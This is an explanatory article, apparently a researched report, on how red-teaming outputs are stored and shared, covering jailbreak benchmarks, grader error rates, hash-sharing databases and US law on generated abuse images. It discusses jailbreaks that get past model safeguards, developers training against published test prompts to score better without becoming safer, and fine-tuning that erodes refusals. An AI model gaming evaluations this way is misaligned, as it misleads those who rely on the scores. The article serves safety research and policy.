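# Storing and sharing harmful AI-generated content for safety research

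## What the material is and why safety research needs it

AI developers and outside researchers test models by trying to make them produce content they should refuse to produce, a practice called red teaming. A successful test produces text, images, audio, video or code that would be dangerous, abusive or illegal to circulate. Researchers have good reasons to keep these harmful generations and share them with one another, since they are the evidence of how a model fails, but they also want to keep them out of circulation. AI research has no settled practice for handling this conflict. Organisations that fight child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda online have faced a similar one for much longer, and they mostly handle it by exchanging identifiers of known files instead of the files themselves.

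Suppose that a team has tested a new model that produces text and images, and an automated grader (a second model that judges the first one's answers) has marked 10,000 of the outputs as harmful. The team has to decide which of them to keep, delete, report to an authority or share. Whatever it decides, it also needs its count of attempts, because the number of harmful outputs alone doesn't show how often the model fails. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million. The outputs may also include illegal child sexual content, which testing can produce by accident. Companies must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that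 receives such reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere.

### Four classes of material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed, altered or generated by AI, is illegal for almost anyone to possess. The team's collection might include an image that the model generated during a test of how it handles adult nudity. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes a US regime in which only law enforcement may access CSAM, train on it or generate it, while developers can obtain little more than identifiers of known files. There are exceptions, and governments are adding more. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes new legal powers for testing models.

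Terrorist material can be legal or illegal to keep, depending on the country, who holds it and what they intend to do with it. An example is a recruitment leaflet that the model drafted in the style of a banned group. Kale and colleagues count extremist content among the areas that are less regulated than CSAM, which gives researchers more freedom but less certainty about what is legal.

Detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks, such as working code that exploits a flaw in common server software, is generally lawful to hold but dangerous because of what a reader could do with it. According to Kale and colleagues, developers may legally build examples of AI-generated malware and train on them, and leading laboratories do. Legality is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous this material is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models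 withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. Before publishing, the researchers assessed their materials by the worst realistic harm, asking, among other things, whether it would be reversible and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources. They scrutinised indiscriminate weapons closely because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and attackers are held back by a lack of specialised knowledge. They scrutinised child sexual exploitation just as closely because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose.

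Much of the material will probably be lawful but abusive or distressing, such as insults aimed at a religious group or a threatening message in the voice of a controlling partner. Researchers sometimes withhold this too. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) examines how chatbots reproduce the language of domestic abusers. The researchers share their codebook, the outline of their prompts and their result tables, but withhold the filled-in prompts and raw harmful outputs because other people could reuse them to do harm. Such text can also distress the people who handle it. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) needed human judgments on harmful requests for *DANGERLENS*, so they warned their two annotators about the violence, self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate in the material, and let them take breaks or skip items.

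The classes overlap. A racist pamphlet may be abusive but legal in one country and criminal in another, and an attack manual can be both hazardous and terrorist material. The team also can't sort the material unless a person or program examines each item, and examining suspected CSAM is itself a legal problem.

### Prompt, output, label and aggregate result

Each item in the collection includes a prompt, which is the request the tester sent, and an output, which is what the model returned. It also includes labels, which are judgments of either one by a person or a grader, such as "violating" or "severity 2". Aggregate results are figures computed from many labels, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Maple and colleagues decided separately whether to release each type of material. They publish their grading rules, the grader's error rates and pooled results, but reserve the prompts,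 responses and human annotations for authorised auditors and researchers.

Prompts are risky because they can be reused. Someone can send a working jailbreak to other models, and a developer can train against a published test prompt so that its model scores better without becoming safer. But a prompt doesn't reliably indicate how harmful the response was. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), annotators rated the severity of prompts and responses independently, on a four-point scale, in 1,250 exchanges with two OpenAI models. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of exchanges. It was more severe in 40 exchanges, 32 of which began with a prompt rated safe. A team that reviewed only the answers to harmful prompts would have found 77% of the harmful responses, and most of what it reviewed would have been harmless. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe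 prompts, 29 were at the lowest harmful level and none at the highest, but a team still can't decide what to delete by reading only its prompts.

The output carries the harm itself, either because a reader could act on it or because seeing it, or passing it on, injures someone.

The main danger with labels is that some are wrong. Measured against human judgments, the grader that Maple and colleagues used passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. The false-alarm rate cannot hold across their whole benchmark, because a grader with that rate would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, and theirs flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Even so, some of the team's 10,000 "harmful outputs" are very likely safe, and some harmful outputs are labeled safe. Labels also reflect their makers' idea of harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*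 (2026) describes an interview with a developer whose team was building a dataset about stigmas and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Anyone who reuses such a dataset inherits that choice, often without noticing. Labels can also help attackers, because labels paired with their prompts show which attacks work.

Aggregate results are the easiest part to publish, though a table showing which models fail on which hazards would also help an attacker choose a target. Maple and colleagues release an overall grade for each system and a figure for each hazard pooled across systems, but not each system's figure on each hazard. They say they withheld those figures because, with 24 starting prompts per hazard and a grader whose errors exceeded their target, they could not give a reliable margin of error. They expect to publish such figures for child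 sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to it would find the numbers valuable.

### What researchers do with the outputs

One use is training classifiers, the filters that developers place around a model to catch harmful requests and answers. A classifier learns from examples, so its makers need material that resembles what it will screen. Kale and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier for child sexual exploitation requires data from real offenders, which most organisations cannot obtain. Researchers publish far more datasets for testing than for training, though. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets on language-model safety and found that 112 were made only for evaluation. The review covers only datasets that anyone can download, so it excludes any that companies and closed programmes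 keep private.

Stored outputs are hardest to replace when researchers need to check automated graders. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six graders on the same 400 responses, which people had already labelled. The graders' F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that were harmful with the share of harmful responses that were flagged, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a harder set of 330 responses, from which its makers had removed the refusals, people had labelled as failures more than a third of the responses that one grader counted as successes. Because Mu used outputs that earlier researchers had released, the comparison required no new harmful benchmark content.

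Graders can also miss harmful responses. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against jailbreaks, one annotator relabelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had caught 69% of the responses that the annotator judged harmful. Most of the 618 were cases on which the grader had split or abstained, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses it caught in the full data. Researchers could not have found the misses from the attack success rate alone.

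Reproducing a result raises the same difficulty. Two graders who each count 300 successes in 1,000 responses may have picked different responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends testing graders against independent reference labels and recording whether they assessed the same responses. Institutional rules prevented Hu and colleagues from redistributing their human-labelled exchanges, and they acknowledge that this limits independent validation. As a partial substitute, they ran their method on 600 public prompts and six models with a grader in place of the human annotators, so outsiders can check the method but not the original numbers.

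Researchers also want to compare models with each other and with last year's models. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points. The models, prompts, attacks and grader all changed between the two versions, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that models have become safer. Running the new grader on the old outputs would remove one of those differences, which is a reason to keep old outputs.

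Finally, some experiments use harmful text as training data. Yang and colleagues gave one copy of each of several small language models ordinary safety training. They trained a second copy on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. The two copies then refused harmful requests about equally well. But when the researchers trained both on a fresh batch of harmful answers, the copy that had been trained on such answers before stopped refusing sooner. This kind of experiment cannot be run with only labels or totals, but readers can follow the finding from aggregate results and a few short excerpts. Yang and colleagues publish those and keep the full harmful answers under controlled access.

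### Four positions

One option is for the team to share only identifiers of its 10,000 outputs. The usual identifier is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that lets others recognise the file without holding it. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as PDQ or PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone slightly alters an image or video, but Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains that it compares the images themselves, not the things they depict. Hashes, web addresses, keywords and account identifiers are all examples of signals, which are shared clues to harmful activity that are not the content itself. Technology companies exchange signals of child sexual exploitation through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals for that year, including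 369,230 hashes and 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI. The team could join Lantern only if it worked for a qualifying company, because the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists researchers among those who are not eligible.

A stricter view is that the team should hold only material it has legal authority to keep, and should leave illegal material to the hotlines and police forces legally allowed to hold it.

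Some researchers favour publishing the material openly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, released jailbreak prompts, attack code and model outputs. The paper acknowledges that the release could lower the barrier to misuse, but argues that reproducible comparison, better tests of defences and scrutiny of misleading safety measurements justify the risk.

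The remaining position is controlled access, in which a custodian, a person or body, holds the outputs and decides who may use them. MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, acts as a custodian when it admits authorised auditors to its records. A less strict form is the gated dataset, whose files users can open only after accepting terms or getting approval. How strict the gate is depends on its settings. On Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and data, owners can choose to review each request by hand, but the default is to admit anyone who agrees to share their contact information, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

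## Sharing identifiers instead of content: how the existing consortia work

The best argument for sharing only identifiers is that one company can act on what another has found while neither makes a further copy.

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a terrorist group's recruitment film. The moderator could warn other sites by sending them the film, but each site would then have to secure its copy, and someone on its staff might leak it. If the film showed the sexual abuse of a child, sending it would be a crime in most countries, and everyone who opened it would add to the harm done to the child. Sending a hash of the film instead avoids these problems. The other sites compare it with hashes of the files on their own services, and if one matches, their moderators can open the copy already there.

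A hosting service nearly always already has the content when it must make a decision about it, so a second copy from another company would add little. But a researcher who wants to check how a grader judged a model's answer often doesn't have the answer, and can't recover it from a hash.

Hashing also spares people from viewing the same material repeatedly. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry tested Facebook's hashing software for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019). They point out that whenever software fails to recognise a known picture, another person has to view it, and they roughly estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone. Even a small company can store a long list of hashes, since a million of the 256-bit hashes they tested would fill 32 megabytes.

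### How a perceptual hash works

Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release of PDQ, a perceptual hashing program that anyone may use and inspect. Microsoft's older PhotoDNA is free too, but users must sign a licence, and Dalins and colleagues report that it goes largely to organisations that deal directly with child exploitation material. PDQ works in four steps:

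1. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes of brightness across the whole picture to rapid ones. It keeps a block of 16 by 16 numbers, each of which measures the strength of one of the coarser patterns.
3. It finds the median of these 256 numbers and replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it isn't. The result is a string of 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters.
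4. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their bits differ. This count is the Hamming distance.

A simplified example with eight numbers instead of 256 shows why a small change to the picture has little effect on the hash. The altered copy is the same picture, compressed.

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: strength | 12 | −3 | 7 | 1 | −8 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
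| Original: bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered copy: strength | 11 | −3 | 8 | 2 | −8 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Altered copy: bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median is 1.5 in both cases. Compression moved only the fourth and eighth numbers across it, so only their bits changed. The first and third numbers also shifted but stayed well above the median. The hashes are 10100101 and 10110100, and the distance between them is 2. An unrelated picture might produce 01100110, which differs from the original hash in four of the eight bits.

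A PDQ hash has 256 bits, and the hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in 128 of them on average. According to Dalins and colleagues, PDQ's developers treat a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match, so a copy that differs in 40 bits would not match. If every bit were a separate coin toss, the number of differing bits between unrelated pictures would have a standard deviation of 8, and the threshold would lie more than 12 standard deviations below the average. False matches are likelier than under this assumption because real pictures are less random. Passport photographs, for instance, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background.

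The documentation of an independent version, pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), gives the threshold as 31, which makes almost no difference. The program splits the numbers at the median, so each hash normally has as many ones as zeros, and the distance between two such hashes is always even.

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material in ten investigations. After they converted each image to a randomly chosen file format, 99.96% of the hashes were still within 30 bits of the original hash, and almost 95% were identical to it. Images shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side were also almost certain to match. PDQ did much worse on cropped and rotated images, which its developers did not design it to handle. A looser threshold would recover some of these, but it would also match more unrelated images.

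SHA-256 also produces 256 bits, but the distance between two SHA-256 hashes doesn't show how similar the files are. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Saving a photograph in another format changes its SHA-256 hash completely, even though the photograph looks the same. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) describes a choice between the very high precision of cryptographic hashes and the higher recall of perceptual ones. Perceptual hashes also take longer to compute. In the Australian tests, 90% of files took no more than 0.02 seconds with MD5, an older cryptographic hash, and about 0.08 seconds with PDQ.

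Thorley was then director of technology at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist content. The database accepts both kinds.

The case for identifiers would be weaker if someone could turn a hash back into the picture. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) rules this out. Thorley wrote more cautiously that nobody can do it easily, and mentioned signs that AI systems can reverse some hashing algorithms. For perceptual hashes, Thorley's account is more believable. A PDQ hash holds 32 bytes, far too few to record a face, and many different pictures could share it. But it describes a coarse pattern of light and dark, and a generative model could fill in the rest with invented detail. This is one reason to treat a list of hashes as confidential.

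### One film through the GIFCT database

Four technology companies founded GIFCT in 2017, and it is now an independent non-profit. If the recruitment film turns up at company A, a GIFCT member, A's staff check whether it fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the criteria for its database. At first the taxonomy covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL. GIFCT added footage streamed or recorded by attackers in 2019, and branded propaganda and attackers' manifestos after a review in 2021. It considers both who produced the content and the behaviour associated with it, such as recruiting or glorifying an attack.

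If the film qualifies, A adds its hash to the database with labels, which can link the film to a group on the UN list, describe the type of behaviour or name a particular attack. A doesn't send the film or any information about the user who posted it, and GIFCT doesn't store source material or users' personal data, according to GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022).

Later, a user uploads the film to company B. B's software hashes the upload, finds the match and flags the upload for human review. A reviewer confirms that it is the same film and decides what to do with it under B's own policies. Adding a hash to the database doesn't automatically remove content from B's service, so companies with different rules can share one database. For example, B might leave up a news report that contains a clip from the film, even if A removes all such clips.

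The reviewer at B can also record whether the labels seem right, and the other participating members can see this feedback. GIFCT reports that by the end of 2025 only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, and the vast majority of that feedback agreed with the labels. Because members choose which hashes to comment on, their agreement is weak evidence about the labels on the other 98%.

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at that point. They represented about 408,000 distinct items, made up of 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files. That is roughly six hashes per item, probably because members use several hashing methods and because every altered copy needs a new cryptographic hash. Some attacks account for many entries. The label for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, is on 119,764 hashes, and the label for the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand,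 is on 90,772.

The number of hashes rose by about 123,500 in 2025, but the number of distinct items did not rise. GIFCT (2025) had already counted about 408,000 items a year earlier. Either most of the new hashes belong to more copies of known material, or members removed about as many items as they added. The database evidently keeps up well with copies, but its size is a much weaker measure of how quickly members find new propaganda.

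About 92% of the hashes have a behaviour label. Three quarters of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction (the film's category), and 2% for imminent credible threats.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven had joined during the year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, while X, a founding member, had left. GIFCT's *Membership* lists six conditions for joining. A company must publish rules against terrorism and violent extremism, let users report content and appeal decisions, and be willing to explore technical tools. It must also issue regular transparency reports, publicly commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights, and support civil-society groups that challenge extremism. To use the database, a member must also complete an information-sharing agreement and follow a code of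 conduct. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use the database or are preparing to, and Anthropic is not among them. The listed companies and services deal mainly with content that users post.

The criterion about producers would be an obstacle for the red team with 10,000 outputs. GIFCT's criteria refer to content from terrorist and violent extremist entities, but a model, rather than the banned group, wrote the recruitment leaflet among the team's outputs. The leaflet would probably not qualify even if the team worked for a member company.

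Sharing hashes greatly reduces the number of copies that companies pass around, but someone still has to keep at least one copy of each original to correct mistakes. Members sometimes withdraw a hash because their retention period has ended and they have deleted the file. They can then no longer check whether the label was right or whether the file still meets the criteria.

### Lists of known child abuse images

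Companies rely heavily on specialist bodies for CSAM lists, because few other organisations can legally examine the images at length. In Britain, the list comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity permitted to search for and assess CSAM.

When someone reports a suspect image, IWF staff first decide whether it meets the threshold for criminal content, as IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains. Assessors then grade its severity and add descriptive data. They assess every image and video by eye, and a separate quality team reviews their work, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. The image's hash goes onto IWF's list, which member companies use to block further uploads and viewing. It also goes into CAID, the British police's database of child abuse images, where it can help investigators. Both the companies and the police can use IWF's assessments, but only IWF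 and the police need to handle the image itself.

The IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 and added 317,101 new ones to its hash list, a figure also given in the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. It had 228 member companies that year. *Our Members* lists another 36 organisations that deploy IWF services, though those services include more than the hash list.

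A company has more reason to trust an IWF hash than a GIFCT hash. Trained assessors at the IWF have checked the image against a legal standard, and colleagues have reviewed their work. At GIFCT, the company that found the material usually makes the decision, and other members rarely comment on it. The IWF's method is labour-intensive because someone has to look at every item before its hash can be used to keep others from seeing it.

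In the United States, NCMEC plays a similar role. When a provider, meaning a company that runs a communication or storage service, finds an image, it reports the image through NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC staff can then add the image's hash to a list for other providers, who compare it with files on their own services and report any match. Companies also contribute hashes directly. Google hashes CSAM that it newly identifies and publishes the number of hashes it has given to NCMEC's database in its *Transparency Report*.

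Section 2258C of Title 18 of the United States Code allows NCMEC to give providers "elements" of the reports it receives. These can include hash values, other unique identifiers and the internet location of an image, but not the image itself. NCMEC may share them only so that providers can stop the online sexual exploitation of children, and providers may use them only for the purposes described in the section. Providers don't have to use the elements, and those that receive them must still report CSAM.

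The section also covers supplying identifiers to law enforcement agencies, but not to independent researchers. A developer that runs a public service could plausibly argue that it is stopping exploitation when it checks uploaded images against the list. A university laboratory that wants the same hashes to study a training dataset is neither a provider nor a law enforcement agency, so it would need some other arrangement with the organizations that hold them.

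### Hashing on the victim's own device

The IWF and NCMEC lists begin with a specialist who has seen the image. Two other services leave that person out. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs, is for adults who fear that someone will share an intimate image of them without their consent. Take It Down, which NCMEC runs, is for images and videos of people who were under 18 at the time. (It is separate from the 2025 US statute of the same name.)

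In both services, the person selects the image on their own phone or computer. Software on the device computes the hash and sends only the hash, so the image never leaves the device. The service passes the hash to participating companies, which look for matches on their platforms and decide whether a matching image breaks their rules. The service doesn't need a copy of the image, and the victim doesn't have to show it to a stranger to get help.

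This is especially useful before anyone has published the image. The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026) reports IWF figures on "sextortion", in which an offender threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim sends money or more extreme images. The IWF recorded 397 cases, 127% more than the year before, and 98% of the victims were boys aged 14 to 17. Most cases reached the IWF through Report Remove, a British service it runs with the NSPCC, a children's charity, in which a child submits the material for the IWF to assess. Take It Down lets a child who has received such a threat add a hash to the list without submitting the image, and participating platforms may then catch the image the first time someone uploads it.

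Nobody has checked the image behind such a hash, though. A person could submit the hash of a news photograph or someone else's holiday picture, by mistake or out of malice. The companies therefore need to examine any matches, and a match from one of these lists is weaker evidence than a match from the IWF's. Hashing on the device also requires the victim to have the file. Victims can hash an image they took themselves or an AI-generated one that an offender sent them, but not an image they have only heard about.

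### Lantern's signals about accounts and behaviour

Hashes can show that two companies have the same file, but not that the adult messaging children on a game is the same person who asks them for pictures on another service. Lantern, the Tech Coalition's exchange, addresses both problems by letting companies share signals about conduct as well as content. Conduct signals include repeated unsolicited contact with minors, attempts to move a conversation to another platform and demands for payment.

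A typical exchange would begin when a gaming company finds an account grooming children. It acts against the account under its own rules and shares an identifier through ThreatExchange, the Meta-developed system that hosts Lantern. A messaging company receives the signal, looks for linked accounts on its own service and investigates them before it acts. According to Tech Coalition guidance, Lantern doesn't enforce anything automatically. Banks and payment companies can also take part, but they only receive signals.

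According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions took part in 2025. Only 23 of the 31 met the programme's criteria for engagement, though that was nearly twice as many as the year before. The 2024 figures come from the *Lantern 2024 Transparency Report*, and those on actions from the full version, the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

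| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating companies | 26 | 31 |
| New signals | nearly 300,000 | 983,602 |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted on | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but the actions that followed fell by more than two thirds, from about 244,000 to 77,000. Only actions on content rose. The rate fell from about four actions for every five signals in 2024 to one for every 13 in 2025.

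This doesn't show that Lantern became less useful. One web address or account can lead an investigator to many others, while a hash may match nothing for years, until someone uploads the file. More than a third of the signals in 2025 were hashes. A few large investigations could also explain the high totals for 2024. But the figures do show that the number of signals is a poor measure of how much abuse an exchange stops. Some of the most serious results are few in number. In 2024 Lantern's signals helped companies flag 81 instances of contact offences, meaning in-person abuse of a child, and 45 of trafficking.

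Unlike a hash, which refers to a file, an account identifier refers to a person, who may turn out to be innocent. Lantern's wider range of signals also weakens the argument that sharing identifiers avoids making more copies of harmful content. Some of the signals are prompts for generative AI, which other people can reuse, so sharing one makes a further copy of something harmful even if no image changes hands. Lantern limits this risk by vetting the companies that take part, which include at least one large AI developer, OpenAI.

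### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

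The agreement lets members share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison training data, and threats, such as people who try to gain unauthorised access to a model. It also covers what members learn about dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act autonomously. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the scope as deliberately narrow and centred on risks to national security and public safety. Its examples do not include CSAM or terrorist propaganda, which Lantern and GIFCT already handle.

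The Forum also requires recipients to use the information only for safety or security purposes. They can, for instance, use it to improve safeguards and monitoring, design evaluations and red-teaming exercises, prepare for incidents, conduct safety research, or generate synthetic training data that addresses known safety gaps. Section 2258C also restricts information to a particular purpose, but the Forum's companies imposed this limit on themselves by contract.

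The Frontier Model Forum differs from the hash databases in that its members share the content itself. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026. A jailbreak is harmful content in its own right, but a company must run it to find out whether its model is vulnerable, which it can't do with a hash. The Forum's members therefore accept the additional copies that GIFCT and NCMEC avoid, and rely on contracts and secure channels to contain them.

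It is less clear whether they also exchange harmful outputs. None of the three categories mentions model responses, and a collection of jailbreaks can consist of prompts alone. But the agreement allows members to share "artifacts" related to jailbreaks, a term broad enough to include the answers a successful attack produced. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop resources on cyber and biological risks from dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. These resources deal with model outputs and evaluation datasets, but guidance about outputs need not contain any dangerous ones. Outsiders can partly answer this question for GIFCT and Lantern from published counts, but the Forum publishes no counts of what its members have shared.

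The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no examples that an outsider could check. It plans to extend the agreement to companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier AI developers, and to share some safety resources that are too sensitive to publish. For now, a university red team couldn't use the agreement to send its 10,000 outputs to the companies or to receive theirs.

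## Holding nothing without legal authority: the law on illegal material

Hash lists of abuse images exist only because the IWF, NCMEC and the police may lawfully examine the originals. People who take the strictest view of harmful material want few organisations to have that authority. They argue that every copy of an abuse image harms the person it shows, so a good research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to keep one. A red team that finds such an image among its outputs should report or destroy it, as its country's law requires.

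Criminal law in the United States and Europe largely follows this view for CSAM. It gives researchers more freedom with terrorist material, and US law hardly restricts possessing weapons information.

### Why a single copy matters

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of real children even if the images aren't legally obscene. The Court later summarized its reasons, as Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*: the image is the product of a crime, its circulation harms the child again, and trade in such images gives people a reason to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban possession of these images even at home. In 2006, Congress found that every viewing of an abuse image repeats the abuse.

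*Paroline v. United States* (2014) shows how hard it is to measure the harm from one copy. Doyle Paroline had two images of a woman known in court as Amy, taken when her uncle abused her as a child. She sought about $3.4 million in restitution from Paroline, although thousands of other people had probably seen the same images. The Supreme Court accepted that Amy couldn't prove her losses would have been smaller without him, but held that he had contributed to her harm and owed her an amount that reflected his part in it.

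A researcher might answer that a laboratory's copy does less harm. Amy suffered from knowing that strangers were viewing her abuse for pleasure, and an encrypted copy she never heard of would add little to that. It could even spare other victims if it helped to train a filter. This is a fair objection to the claim that every copy does equal harm. But Amy would have no say in who studied the image, and any archive can leak. A general exemption for research would also let each team judge the value of its own work, and people caught with abuse images sometimes claim to be researchers. Police forces keep copies too, because convicting offenders and identifying children is worth the added risk. The disagreement is over who may decide that a copy is justified, and defenders of the strict rule want legislators to decide in advance.

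### Generated images in US law

The argument from harm needs a victim, and a generated image may not have one. Federal law only partly follows this distinction. Section 2256(8) of Title 18 defines child pornography, the statutory term, as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets any of these conditions:

1. Its production involved a real minor engaging in the conduct.
2. It is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor engaging in the conduct.
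3. Someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in the conduct.

Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute such material. The definition covers only visual depictions, so a model's sexual text about a child falls outside it, though general obscenity law may still apply if someone distributes the text.

An image with a real child's likeness has an obvious victim, even if nobody abused the child to make it. Most federal appeals courts that have considered such images have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect them, because they damage the child's reputation, privacy and emotional wellbeing. The Eighth Circuit disagreed about images made without any photograph of abuse, but still allowed the prosecution of a man who had distributed one. Pfefferkorn reads section 2252A as not prohibiting simple possession of these images.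 Relying on that reading would be risky for a research team, because in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for possessing them.

Images of children who don't exist are harder to classify. If the model's training data included photographs of abuse, Pfefferkorn sees a strong argument that the images involved real children, because someone had to keep circulating those children's pictures to train the model. A red team usually can't apply this test because it rarely knows everything that went into another company's model and can't tell from the output.

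If neither the training data nor the image involves a real child, the Constitution limits what Congress may ban. A 1996 statute covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor, but the Supreme Court struck down that wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that virtual images might encourage abusers, sustain the market for real images, and help defendants who claimed that their real images were virtual. The Court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that a virtual image records no crime and that the state can't ban protected speech to make unprotected speech easier to prosecute.

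Congress replaced the wording in 2003 with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn finds little difference between the two phrases, and knew of no court that had ruled on the newer one by early 2024. Under Section 2252A, defendants also have a defence if they can prove that the image was made without using an actual minor, unless it shows an identifiable child. Someone who holds a realistic generated image would therefore have to prove where it came from.

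The 2003 statute also added section 1466A, which covers obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), an image is obscene if it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. An image probably doesn't gain scientific value because an experiment produced it, since courts consider the value of the work itself. Prosecutors seldom used the section before realistic image generators appeared. Pfefferkorn counted 138 federal cases citing it by December 2023, compared with 7,475 citing section 2252A.

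The most important recent ruling is the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make realistic sexual images of young children, and then sent such images to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. They conceded that they couldn't link the images to any real child. On 25 August 2026, the court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It relied on *Free Speech Coalition* and on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material in a person's home. The other charges were not part of the appeal, and they stand.

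This is little help to a research team. *Stanley* protects possession in the home, not on a company's server or in a university laboratory. It also doesn't protect people who receive obscene images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images and held that it didn't matter whether the children were real. The *Anderegg* ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and it considered the statute only as applied to the facts alleged against one man.

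The protection may not last, either. The Seventh Circuit judges wrote that today's image generators were probably unimaginable in 2002 and that they had concerns about the existing rules, which only the Supreme Court can change. One judge wrote in a concurrence that courts need more guidance from the Court, as Mealey's reported in *7th Circuit* (2026). Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the Court to act. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the scale of AI generation warrants reconsidering the Court's 2002 reasoning, and *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) calls for clearer rules on obscenity and virtual images.

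### What a US team can do with an image it finds

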